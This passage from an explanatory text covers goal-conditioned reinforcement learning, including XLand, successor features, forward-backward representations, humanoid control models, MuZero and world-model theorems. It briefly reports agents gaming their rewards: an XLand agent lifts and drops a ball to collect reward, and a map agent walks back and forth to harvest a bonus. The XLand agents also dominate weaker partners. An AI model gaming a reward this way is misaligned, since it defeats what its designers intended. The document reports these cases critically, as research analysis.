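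A deeper network could not make up for missing experience. When a shallow network collected the data, a deep network trained on that data did about as badly as another shallow one. Extra depth also improved results little or not at all on OGBench, a set of tasks in which the agent learns only from existing recordings.

### Agents that set their own goals

Designers can randomly draw the goals an agent practises, or they can let the agent choose them, as in the experiment where pairs of agents learned to agree on goals by exchanging messages. Researchers call agents that set their own goals autotelic.

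*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example called CARL. CARL acts on Lenia, a simulated grid of cells that all change by the same fixed rule and can form lifelike moving patterns. A small disturbance may turn a pattern, dissolve it or make it spread across the whole grid, so even an experienced person would struggle to steer one by hand. At the start of each episode, CARL samples a goal, such as a direction for the pattern to move in. It then raises or lowers the values of a few cells at a time and receives a reward that depends on the goal.

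Once CARL was trained, people guided patterns through a maze by giving it directions, which they could change as they went. CARL chose which cells to alter. It had learned by trial and error to give a simple form of help with a changing goal, though the person had to express the goal as one of the directions CARL could accept. Cvjetko and colleagues also report that the trained agents worked under some update rules they had not encountered before.

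### XLand

The largest early test of training on varied goals was DeepMind's XLand project of 2021. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, describes a program they built to generate three-dimensional worlds and games for up to three players. Each goal uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine simple conditions, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The player earns a reward for every moment its goal is true. It receives its own goal as an input but cannot see the other players' goals or its own reward.

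Most randomly drawn tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the researchers kept choosing new tasks to suit its current ability. They accepted a task only if the agent rarely got a high score on it but reliably did better than a player moving at random. In one comparison, removing this selection cut the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%. Early agents also practised achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. Without either technique, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful.

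The final test used 11,746 tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. The agent earned some reward in 95% of them. The rest were impossible, for instance because the agent had to make another player hold an object. Earning some reward can mean satisfying the goal for a single moment, so the researchers also compared each score with a reference score based on agents they had trained earlier. The new agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in nine tasks out of ten and at least 112% in half of all tasks. The reference agents were not perfect players, so 100% does not mean perfect play.

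Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent had never trained on these games, but it played them competently. In another task, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube without the black and yellow cubes being near each other. It moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds until it found an arrangement that worked, then left them alone.

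The agent was less good at finding the best strategy. One game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each colour of sphere beats another, and the opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The agent earned points by taking the yellow sphere from the opponent, but did not look for the purple one, which would have beaten yellow. In another game, the goal was to keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. An earlier version of the agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, collecting its reward while the ball was in the air. This satisfied the goal as written, but was probably not what a person who asked for it would have wanted.

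Some of the tests are directly relevant to cooperation. In one, the agent could score by moving either of two equally distant spheres, but the other player needed one of them. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it left that sphere alone, even though this did not increase its average reward. In a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can either cooperate or try to dominate, well-trained agents increasingly cooperated with copies of themselves but tended to dominate less trained partners. This is a bad sign for agents meant to help others, since their partners may well be less skilled than they are.

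### A Minecraft model with pictures as goals

In July 2026 the robotics company Pantograph described Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that plays Minecraft. The user gives Pan a picture of the result they want, such as a finished tower (Pantograph, *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*).

Pantograph trained Pan by applying hindsight relabelling to videos of people playing. A later frame of each video served as the goal for the earlier part, whatever the player had been trying to do. From these examples, a model can learn roughly how likely a goal is to come about from a given scene, and what a player pursuing it would probably see next. The videos do not record which buttons the players pressed, so the company taught Pan to play using a smaller set of recordings that include actions. Alex, one of the company's founders, said the videos totalled about 500,000 hours.

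The team designed its tests after training Pan, with goals such as extending a cobblestone wall, adding a wooden floor to a house, and harvesting and replanting a crop. Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, find particular objects and build structures on command, without having trained specifically on any of these goals. Pan may well have seen many similar walls and floors in the videos, so the goals were probably new combinations of familiar things. Alex described Pan as "a lot less consistent" than the hand-programmed characters in ordinary games, though capable of more varied behaviour.

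Pan is much closer than the Overcooked agents to a partner that can help with any house. But it learned mostly from other players' trial and error instead of its own, so it provides little evidence of how flexible an agent could become by acting and collecting rewards alone.

### What a goal input leaves out

These agents show that an agent that has practised many goals by trial and error can often pursue a new one immediately, but only within the limits set by its training goals. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that this generalisation relies on the network's ability to interpolate, or fill in the gaps between the goals it has practised. That fits the 24% score for goals in the unfamiliar fourth room.

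The user also has to express the goal in a form the policy accepts. A CARL agent accepts directions, the robot arm accepts a position and Pan accepts a picture. A picture can specify too much or too little. If someone gives Pan a picture of a finished wall at sunset, the picture alone doesn't show whether the sunset is part of the goal. Instructions in ordinary language avoid some of these problems but introduce others, which a later section covers.

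A goal that describes only a final state cannot express preferences about how to get there. Suppose someone wants the agent to go from S to A but to avoid N, where a child is asleep. The routes through N and M both reach A in two steps, so giving the policy A as its input does not favour the route through M. Adding "and not at N" to the goal, as the XLand format allows, does not help, because an agent at A satisfies this condition even if it has just come through N. A designer could add a record of visited places to the state, or penalise steps into N during training, but would have to anticipate the request. Forward-backward representations, which the next section explains, can take a whole reward function as the goal instead of a single state.

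Someone also still has to tell the policy which goal to pursue, because it does not infer the goal from a partner's behaviour. A goal-conditioned value function Q(s, a, g) could help infer it, since it provides the action values that inverse planning needs for each possible goal. But training on commanded goals gives the agent no reason to learn this inference, because its input always includes the right goal.

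## Predicting future states separately from rewards

Someone who wants the agent to reach A without waking the child at N cares about the route as well as the destination. If the agent had stored, for every step, which places it would pass through afterwards and how soon, it could meet this request immediately by adding up what those places are worth.

### Successor features

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which describes each state by how often the agent will visit every other state if it follows a fixed policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea from states to features, which can be any numbers that describe a step. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features:

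r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is the list of features and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. In a factory, for example, the features could be the amount of each product and the weights could be today's prices. The prices may change every day while the production line stays the same.

Since all the rewards in an action value use the same weights, we can move them outside the sum:

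Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

φ₁ describes the next step, φ₂ the step after it, and so on. The list ψ(s, a) contains the successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. They depend on the paths and the policy, but not on the weights. An agent can learn them in much the same way as action values. After each step it moves ψ(s, a) towards φ + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action, so each feature plays the part of a reward.

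On the map, we can use one feature for each place, equal to 1 when a step enters that place and 0 otherwise. The table gives some successor features for the policy trained for A. This policy goes from S to M, and from M or N to A, where it stops.

| Step | S | N | M | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to N | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| S to M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| N to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
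| N to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| N to S | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

The column for A contains the old action values, which are the same for the steps from N to B and from N to S. The other columns distinguish the two steps.

Suppose that passing M now gives a reward of 0.5 and reaching A still gives 1. From S, moving to M now has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and moving to N has a value of 0.9, although the old values were tied. If instead each visit to N gives a reward of −0.5 because of the sleeping child, moving to N has a value of −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 and moving to M has a value of 0.9. In both cases the agent picks the better route without any new experience.

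Once the agent reaches M, going on to A scores 1, but going back to S scores 1.26 because the agent would collect the bonus at M again on its way to A. The agent will therefore walk back and forth between S and M and never reach A. This is the best policy for the reward as written, with a return of 2.63, but it is probably not what the designer intended.

### Choosing from a library of policies

If only B gives a reward, moving from S to N and moving from S to M both score 0, because the policy for A never visits B from either N or M. At N, the agent would choose the step to B, which scores 1, but at S the tied scores don't tell it which way to move. It needs a second policy that does visit B. With the policy trained for B, moving to N scores 0.9 and moving to M scores 0.729.

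Barreto and colleagues combine such policies with a rule called generalised policy improvement:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

At every step, the agent uses the new weights to score every action under every policy in its library, then takes the action with the highest score. This lets it switch between policies from one step to the next. People appeared to do something similar in the experiment where the values of resources changed between rounds.

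Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the action values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library from every state. If the action values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε on the map. A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. This limit shrinks as the new weights get closer to weights for which the library already has a good policy.

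This limit can be too loose to be useful. If an agent on the map has only learned to reach A and now has to reach B, the limit on its loss is about 28, but the most it could lose is 1. The theorem supports the intuition that an agent should do well on tasks similar to ones it has solved, but an agent may need a large library before the theorem guarantees much.

In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting objects of three kinds on its way to a goal. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, creating a new task each time, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reuses old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The agent with successor features did well even when it had to learn the features from data collected during the first 20 tasks.

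In another experiment, a simulated robot arm practised reaching four targets and also got better at reaching eight others. But the researchers had anticipated the new goals, because the features they gave the arm were its distances to all 12 targets. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), showed that some guarantees still hold when the features cannot express the new reward exactly.

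All this work aims at zero-shot RL, in which an agent handles a new reward without further training. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual definition also rules out planning and "substantial computation", but leaves "substantial" undefined. They propose a strict standard, under which the time needed to find a policy for a new reward must not grow with the number of policies the agent has learned. Generalised policy improvement does not meet this standard, because the agent has to check every policy it has learned.

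Borsa and colleagues' universal successor features meet this standard. They replace the library with one network that takes the weights as input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. But someone still has to choose the features or a method for learning them, and this choice determines which rewards the agent can handle.

### Forward-backward representations

The agent on the map can handle any reward that depends on where it goes if it has one feature for every place. A robot cannot have a feature for every state, because its joints can be in infinitely many positions. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed a way to learn a compact substitute from experience, without a reward or hand-picked features.

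The method starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of times the agent visits s′ after taking action a in state s. The table above lists successor measures for one policy. To get an action value for any reward function, we multiply each entry by the reward for that place and add the results.

A forward-backward representation, or FB for short, compresses these tables for a whole family of policies. Each policy has its own list of d numbers, z, and the method learns two functions that also produce lists of d numbers:

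M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward part, F, summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a and then follows policy z. The backward part, B, summarises how the agent can get to s′. The last factor, ρ(s′), is the share of the training data in which the agent was at s′. In every state, policy z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

When someone supplies a reward, the agent calculates z by averaging over states from its training data:

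z = average of r(s′) B(s′)

Multiplying the successor measure by the reward and summing over all states gives F(s, a, z) · z, which is the action value of policy z for this reward. By definition, policy z always takes the action with the highest value. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own action values is optimal, so if F and B are exact, the agent has found the best policy for the new reward by calculating one average.

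In the sleeping child example, let B(s′) be a list of five numbers with a 1 for the place s′ and 0 for the others, and let each place make up a fifth of the data. The reward is 1 for reaching A and −0.5 for entering N, so z has the entries 0.2 for A, −0.1 for N and 0 for the rest. F is the matching row of the table divided by a fifth. For the step from S to M, F has the entries 5 for M and 4.5 for A. For the step from S to N, it has 5 for N and 4.5 for A.

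| Step | F · z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| S to M | 4.5 × 0.2 | 0.9 |
| S to N | 4.5 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 | 0.4 |

These are the same scores as before. The lists offer no advantage on this tiny map, because each has as many entries as there are places. In a larger world, each list must have far fewer entries than there are places.

Training needs no reward. Each update uses a random z, a recorded step from s to s′ and an unrelated state s⁺ from the data, and reduces

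loss = [ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γ F(s′, a′, z)·B(s⁺) ]² − 2 F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

where a′ is the action that policy z would take in s′. The squared part makes the predicted visits to s⁺ from s agree with the discounted prediction from s′, one step later. The last part raises the prediction for s′, which the agent really did reach.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. With long enough lists, FB agents reached single goals about as often as agents trained only to reach goals. In Ms. Pacman, FB agents learned faster than a Q-learning network with hindsight relabelling.

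The same agents could pursue goals that an ordinary goal-conditioned policy cannot take as input, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places. To set this goal, the researchers took B for the target and subtracted a multiple of B for each forbidden place. When they added B for two targets, the agent went to the nearer one. The paper illustrates these abilities with sample routes and does not measure how often the agents succeed.

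### What short lists leave out

Compression loses information about the reward. If a reward has no correlation with any of the numbers in B, the average of B weighted by that reward is 0, and the agent behaves as if there were no reward. Touati and Ollivier expected short lists to preserve the broad layout of a world and blur its details. This happened in their maze, where an agent with 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal. About 100 numbers were enough for Ms. Pacman.

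In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. The map has 10 such combinations, and a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many. Any shorter representation gives predicted values that are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. The proof covers only the worst case, so it does not establish how often this happens for rewards that someone actually wants.

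FB may also fail to settle on a solution. Its policies use F to choose actions, and F predicts where those policies lead, so each depends on the other. Zheng and colleagues showed that the usual proof of convergence does not work for such a loop, though FB might still converge for some other reason. When they trained FB in a world with just three states and three actions, it still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

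Their alternative, one-step FB, avoids the loop by learning successor measures only for the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent then improves on that policy by one step of lookahead, much as the agent on the map used the policy for A to choose the route through M. In the three-state world, one-step FB became almost exact within 40,000 training steps. It can miss the best policy when several rounds of improvement are needed to find it, but on average it did 24% better than FB across 10 groups of simulated tasks. On tasks with a four-legged robot it scored 645, compared with 246 for FB, while in two groups it scored slightly lower than FB.

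Methods other than FB make different errors. A library may lack a suitable policy, and hand-picked features may be unable to express the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a grid of 104 squares and found that their total errors were similar but had different causes.

### Meta Motivo

Random practice seldom teaches an agent to control a simulated human body, because the body keeps falling over. A team at Meta therefore built Meta Motivo, an FB model that controls such a body and also learns from recordings of people. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes training it with 8,902 recorded movements, about 29 hours of walking, dancing, household activities and other motion. The recordings show body positions but not the forces that produced them.

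The training method turns each recorded movement into a z by averaging B over its states. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish states in the recording from states that the agent reaches with the same z. In addition to the usual FB objective, the agent earns a bonus for reaching states that look recorded. Some of the z's used for practice come from the recordings, some come from states the agent has already reached, and some are random, so the model uses more of its capacity on plausible tasks.

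The researchers then tested the model on maximising 45 rewards (such as for moving at a certain speed or raising an arm), reaching 50 poses, and following recorded movements. It had not trained specifically on any of these tasks. They compared it with the best specialised method for each kind of test. For rewards and poses, this was an agent trained from scratch on each task. The table shows Meta Motivo's results as a percentage of the specialised results.

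| Test | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Earning reward | 61% | 72% |
| Staying close to a pose | 69% | 84% |
| Reaching a pose | 48% | 67% |
| Matching new movements overall | 80% | 96% |
| Following new movements without straying | 88% | 89% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report an average score of 73.4% for the smaller model. Four of the seven scores in this average measure how well the model follows movements, and two of those four use movements from the training set. If rewards, poses and movements are weighted equally, the average is 68%. Following movements is also the task closest to what the model learned from the recordings, so the reward scores are better evidence of how well it handles new goals.

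The model needed about 12 seconds to work out z for a new reward and complete a 300-step episode. A planning program with a perfect simulator earned about 18% more reward but took at least 30 minutes per episode.

Fifty people also watched videos of Meta Motivo and the agents trained from scratch. In the reward tasks, they judged that both succeeded about equally often, although the agents trained from scratch had earned more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of these tasks and the other agents in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to move, and the recordings supplied a sensible default. A helper needs such defaults because people rarely spell out everything they want.

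Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so it cannot find its way around a room or handle objects. It also has trouble with tasks unlike the recordings, including movements on the ground, and it sometimes falls or stands in unnatural ways.

### From simulation to real robots

In November 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta applied the same approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1 (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *BFM-Zero*). They trained their model entirely in simulation, using 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. During training they varied physical details such as the robot's weight and the friction of the floor so that the model would not rely on exact values. They also penalised movements that might damage the robot.

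A single model let the real robot follow dances and sports movements, take up poses and respond to rewards for walking speed, arm height or crouching. The researchers could add rewards together, for example to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. When someone kicked it, pushed it or dragged it to the ground, it recovered and resumed its task. These tests covered a few selected tasks, and the paper reports no success rates for them.

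Li and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much performance the model lost by becoming robust enough for a real robot. They compared it with an idealised version that had complete information and trained without physical variation. The practical model was 2.47% worse at following movements, 10.65% worse at reaching poses and 25.86% worse at earning reward. Part of the problem may be that the model turns a reward into z by averaging over a random sample of stored states. For one reward, a few of these samples produced policies that performed very poorly.

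When the first z does not work well, the robot's operators can search for a better one without changing the network. The robot lost control within five seconds when it tried to stand on one leg with 4 kg attached to its torso. After a search in a simulator, it kept its balance for more than 15 seconds. Adapting this way is no longer zero-shot, but it takes much less computation than retraining the model.

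Both humanoid models relied on recordings of people, and no comparable collection exists for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained an FB model for the four-legged Unitree Go2 without such recordings. When the simulated robot explored by following random values of z, its experience became less varied over time, and it dragged its feet. Adding a penalty for dragging made it explore even less.

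To solve this, they estimated how often the robot had been in each kind of state and chose rarely visited states as practice goals. The robot practised these goals 80% of the time and random ones 20%. This produced the most varied experience and the best average score on 17 tests of walking at a given speed and direction, mainly because the robot coped better with high speeds. On tests of tilting the body, it did about as well as the best alternative overall, but worse at small angles. The trained model also worked on the real robot, which people steered with a joystick.

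Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues had told the robot to explore its speed for the walking tasks and its tilt for the others. Without this guidance, it might have spent its time on unusual states that no one would ask for. Their model still performs poorly on tasks that require behaviour far outside its training data. The formula for z has the same weakness. If the training data for the map never included B, a reward at B would not enter the average, and z would be 0.

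### Goals that are not sums of rewards

FB can in principle handle any reward function, but some goals are not sums of rewards. Suppose someone wants the agent to use the routes through N and M equally often, so that neither wears out. If both routes give the same reward, always going through N yields as much as alternating, and if one gives more, the agent should always take that one. No fixed reward for each visit therefore makes equal use the single best choice. Standard FB also normally learns policies that always take the same action in the same state.

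*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that also learns policies with varying amounts of randomness. It adds a bonus for unpredictable actions during training, and the size of z determines how random a policy is. When someone specifies a goal, the method samples 1,024 values of z, predicts which states the policy for each one would visit, and picks the policy whose visits best fit the goal.

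They tested it in a simple world where the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. On the task of covering the plane evenly, the new method scored 0.90 and standard FB scored 0.37. On a task with a constraint, the new method scored 0.65 and standard FB scored 0, though the new method's results varied widely over the three training runs. Both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. The new method relied on an additional model to predict where each policy would go, and without that model its score for covering the plane fell to 0.49. Searching through 1,024 candidates also takes longer than calculating one average, so the method does not meet Di Ventura and colleagues' strict standard for zero-shot RL.

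### Where the reward comes from

In all these methods, a person still has to say what they want, whether as a reward function, a target pose or a recorded movement. This is much easier than training a new agent, but the result depends on the person describing what they want correctly. An agent that can immediately maximise any reward will walk back and forth between S and M as soon as someone gives it a carelessly written bonus.

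Successor features could make it easier to infer a reward from someone's behaviour. An agent with universal successor features or an FB model can calculate the action values needed for inverse planning for any number of candidate rewards, without separate training for each. Barreto and colleagues also suggest that an agent could determine the weights directly from what it observes, before it receives any reward. Both approaches still need a prior over what people are likely to want and a model of the mistakes they make.

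Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero can already turn someone's movements into a z, but only to copy them. They compute this z by averaging over the states in a recording, which assumes the person wanted to be in those states. If a similar model watched a man with his arms full of magazines bump into a closed cabinet, it would learn to bump into the cabinet, whereas an 18-month-old might open the door for him.

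## Whether an agent with many goals needs a model of its world

Successor features predict what will happen if the agent keeps following one policy. A world model predicts only the result of a single action, and the agent works out later results by planning. Planning takes more computation for each new reward, but it doesn't require a stored set of policies.

### Planning again for a new reward

Suppose the agent on the map has stored where each path leads, and the reward moves from A to B. The agent keeps the stored paths, which don't depend on the reward. It swaps the old reward for the new one, sets all its action values back to 0 and recalculates them with the rule

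Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The model supplies the next state, s′, so the agent doesn't have to move to find it. In the first sweep through all the paths, only the step from N to B gets a value, which is 1. The second sweep gives 0.9 to the steps into N from S and A. The third gives 0.81 to the steps into S and A, and the fourth gives 0.729 to the steps into M. If an action can lead to several places, the model stores a probability for each one, P(s′ | s, a), and the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

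*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes this separation between rewards and the effects of actions in a general description of agents, so that experience from any task can help train the model. Zhu also notes that researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Some apply it to programs that predict the next frame of a video without knowing which action the agent takes. Such a program averages over whatever the people in its training videos did, which limits its use for planning.

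The agent must also be able to calculate the new reward from the states its model predicts. This is easy on the map, where the model predicts places, but some models predict states that are harder to recognise.

### What MuZero's model predicts

The RL program MuZero plays go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by planning with a learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. One network turns the current state into a list of numbers. A second takes this list and an action, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. A third estimates from each list how good the position is and which actions look promising. MuZero uses all three to try out many sequences of moves before choosing its next move.

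Training compares MuZero's predicted rewards, values and action choices with targets from real play and from its own search. It never compares the model's new internal state with the actual state that followed, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help predict those three quantities.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give a precise account of what such a model has to get right. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Looking one step ahead under a policy π gives

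T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

where π chooses the action. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the correct T_π v for every policy and function in those sets. It is properly value-equivalent for a set of policies if it predicts the correct return for each of them from every state. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model which does this for all deterministic policies is good enough to find the best policy for the reward in question. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards proper value equivalence.

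A model can meet this standard for one policy and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the agent trained to reach A has a model that swaps two of the paths from N, predicting that the path to B leads to S and the path to S leads to B. S and B are both two steps from A, so the model predicts the correct return for the agent's policy from every place. But if the reward moves to B, an agent planning with this model will walk from N to S.

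Checking the model against more policies would expose this mistake. For example, one policy steps from N towards B and from B back to N, but goes from S to M and from M to A. An agent following it from N never reaches A and gets a return of 0, but the faulty model predicts 0.81.

Grimm and colleagues proved that even a model that passes every such check may predict anything about features that never affect the return. If a lamp comes on whenever the agent enters N, but only reaching A earns a reward, the model doesn't need to predict the lamp. If someone later wants the lamp on, a model that doesn't predict it will be useless for planning how to turn it on.

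### Testing MuZero's model

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared each agent's learned model with the real rules of the game.

The models predicted the results of the agents' own policies accurately for the first few steps, but less accurately further ahead. The researchers also checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later, so they would have been little help in finding those policies.

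To see how much the model contributed to planning, the researchers removed MuZero's separate value estimates from the search. They then ran the search with and without guidance from the learned policy.

| Game | Search without the policy's guidance | Search with the policy's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but much worse than with the real rules | Improved on the policy, but much less than with the real rules |
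| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Improved on the policy, but much less than with the real rules |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Did no better than the policy alone |

The policy's guidance helped partly because it kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

These experiments show that MuZero's model is unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues kept the reward the same throughout, so they did not test what happens when it changes. The claim that the model depends on the reward it was trained on is therefore an inference from the training objective. It is plausible because a new goal usually calls for unfamiliar behaviour, and MuZero's lists of numbers need not contain the information that the new reward depends on.

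The direct evidence on new tasks is mixed. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) reports that, without further training, MuZero did better than Q-learning on unfamiliar tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It also suggests that value-equivalent models may suit new tasks poorly, because they may overweight features that mattered in the old ones. Models that also learn to predict the next image might do better, but He and colleagues did not test any.

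### What success at many goals requires

MuZero can play well with a rough model because each game has a fixed reward. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must learn to pursue many goals. They proved that an observer can calculate the environment's transition probabilities, within a margin of error, from the choices such an agent makes when given different goals.

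A goal in their proof is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching N, then A, then S. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals, here three. A goal can also be several such sequences joined by "or", and its depth is then the length of the longest one.

The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. So if the best agent could achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

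For an agent like this, the error in each estimated transition probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the path from N to B is icy, so an agent that takes it reaches B with probability 0.5 and otherwise slides back to N. If the failure rate is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the error in estimating this probability from the agent's choices is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. The estimate therefore falls between about 0.425 and 0.575.

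Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9, the maximum error is 0.22 at depth 101 but 0.07 at depth 1,001. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the path led to B only 1% of the time, the first agent's maximum error would be about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of 0.01. The agent might then treat the path as if it never led to B.

### Reading the probabilities from the agent's choices

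The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. For the icy path, the agent takes one of two first actions and then tries the path 50 times. After one action, it succeeds if it reaches B at most k times, and after the other, it succeeds if it reaches B more than k times. The first action therefore shows which bet the agent has chosen. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, taking the path from N and getting the right result, so 50 attempts plus the first action give a depth of 101.

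When k is 24, the bet on "more than 24" wins with probability 0.56 and the bet on "at most 24" with probability 0.44. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must win with probability at least 0.50, so it has to choose "more than 24". When k is 25, the two probabilities are swapped and it has to choose "at most 25". The switch at 25 out of 50 gives the exactly correct estimate of 0.5. The bound of 0.075 is looser because it comes from a simpler formula that has to cover every case.

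Agents that only need the right result from their next action do not need this information. If the icy path is the only way to reach B from N, an agent that wants to be at B after one step should take it whether it works 50% or 90% of the time, so we cannot infer the probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect success at such immediate goals does not let us usefully narrow down the transition probabilities.

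They also tried a version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Weaker assumptions

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. Several later papers study cases where some of these assumptions do not hold.

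*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether real agents can be good at every goal. It proves that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal, at least if its choices are deterministic and depend only on the current state and the goal. We therefore cannot assume that ever deeper goals will reveal an ever more accurate model of the whole world.

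Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An agent may know the icy path well and know little about the rest of the map. Part of their error bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, but another part depends on the failure rate and stays at about 0.03 for the icy path when that rate is 0.1. The test also requires the transition's true probability as an input, so it can be used to confirm what an agent knows but not to discover an unknown transition.

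In February 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could toss a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also weaker, rising from 0.075 to 0.12 for the icy path at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1.

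Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal a deterministic agent's probabilities. The original bets contain a vast number of alternatives, because each possible order of successes and failures counts separately. The new goals have only two alternatives, such as reaching B on all r attempts or missing it on all s attempts.

The same paper extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but this result depends on how the goals are defined. They refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. After the first action, the agent can even act optimally by moving at random, because the goals set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if delays were penalized. It would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, because an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without knowing where any path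 leads.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies observable goals of this kind. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so success does not generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities. But the agent needs a memory that distinguishes between past experiences that require different predictions. For fully visible worlds, Nayebi shows that good average performance is enough to recover an approximate model. This helps explain why the method of Richens and colleagues worked on agents that failed at some goals.

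The environment may also change from one episode to the next. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out from their own experience which environment they are in. Any information such an agent has about its current environment has to be in its memory.

### Information in a policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their conclusion concerns what the agent ends up knowing, and it does not rule out model-free training. For example, the learning rule for Kaelbling's table of distances to every goal never stores where a path leads, but an entry of 1 for a step and a goal means that the step leads straight to that goal. Anyone with the complete table can therefore redraw the map, which they could not do from the action values of an agent trained only for A.

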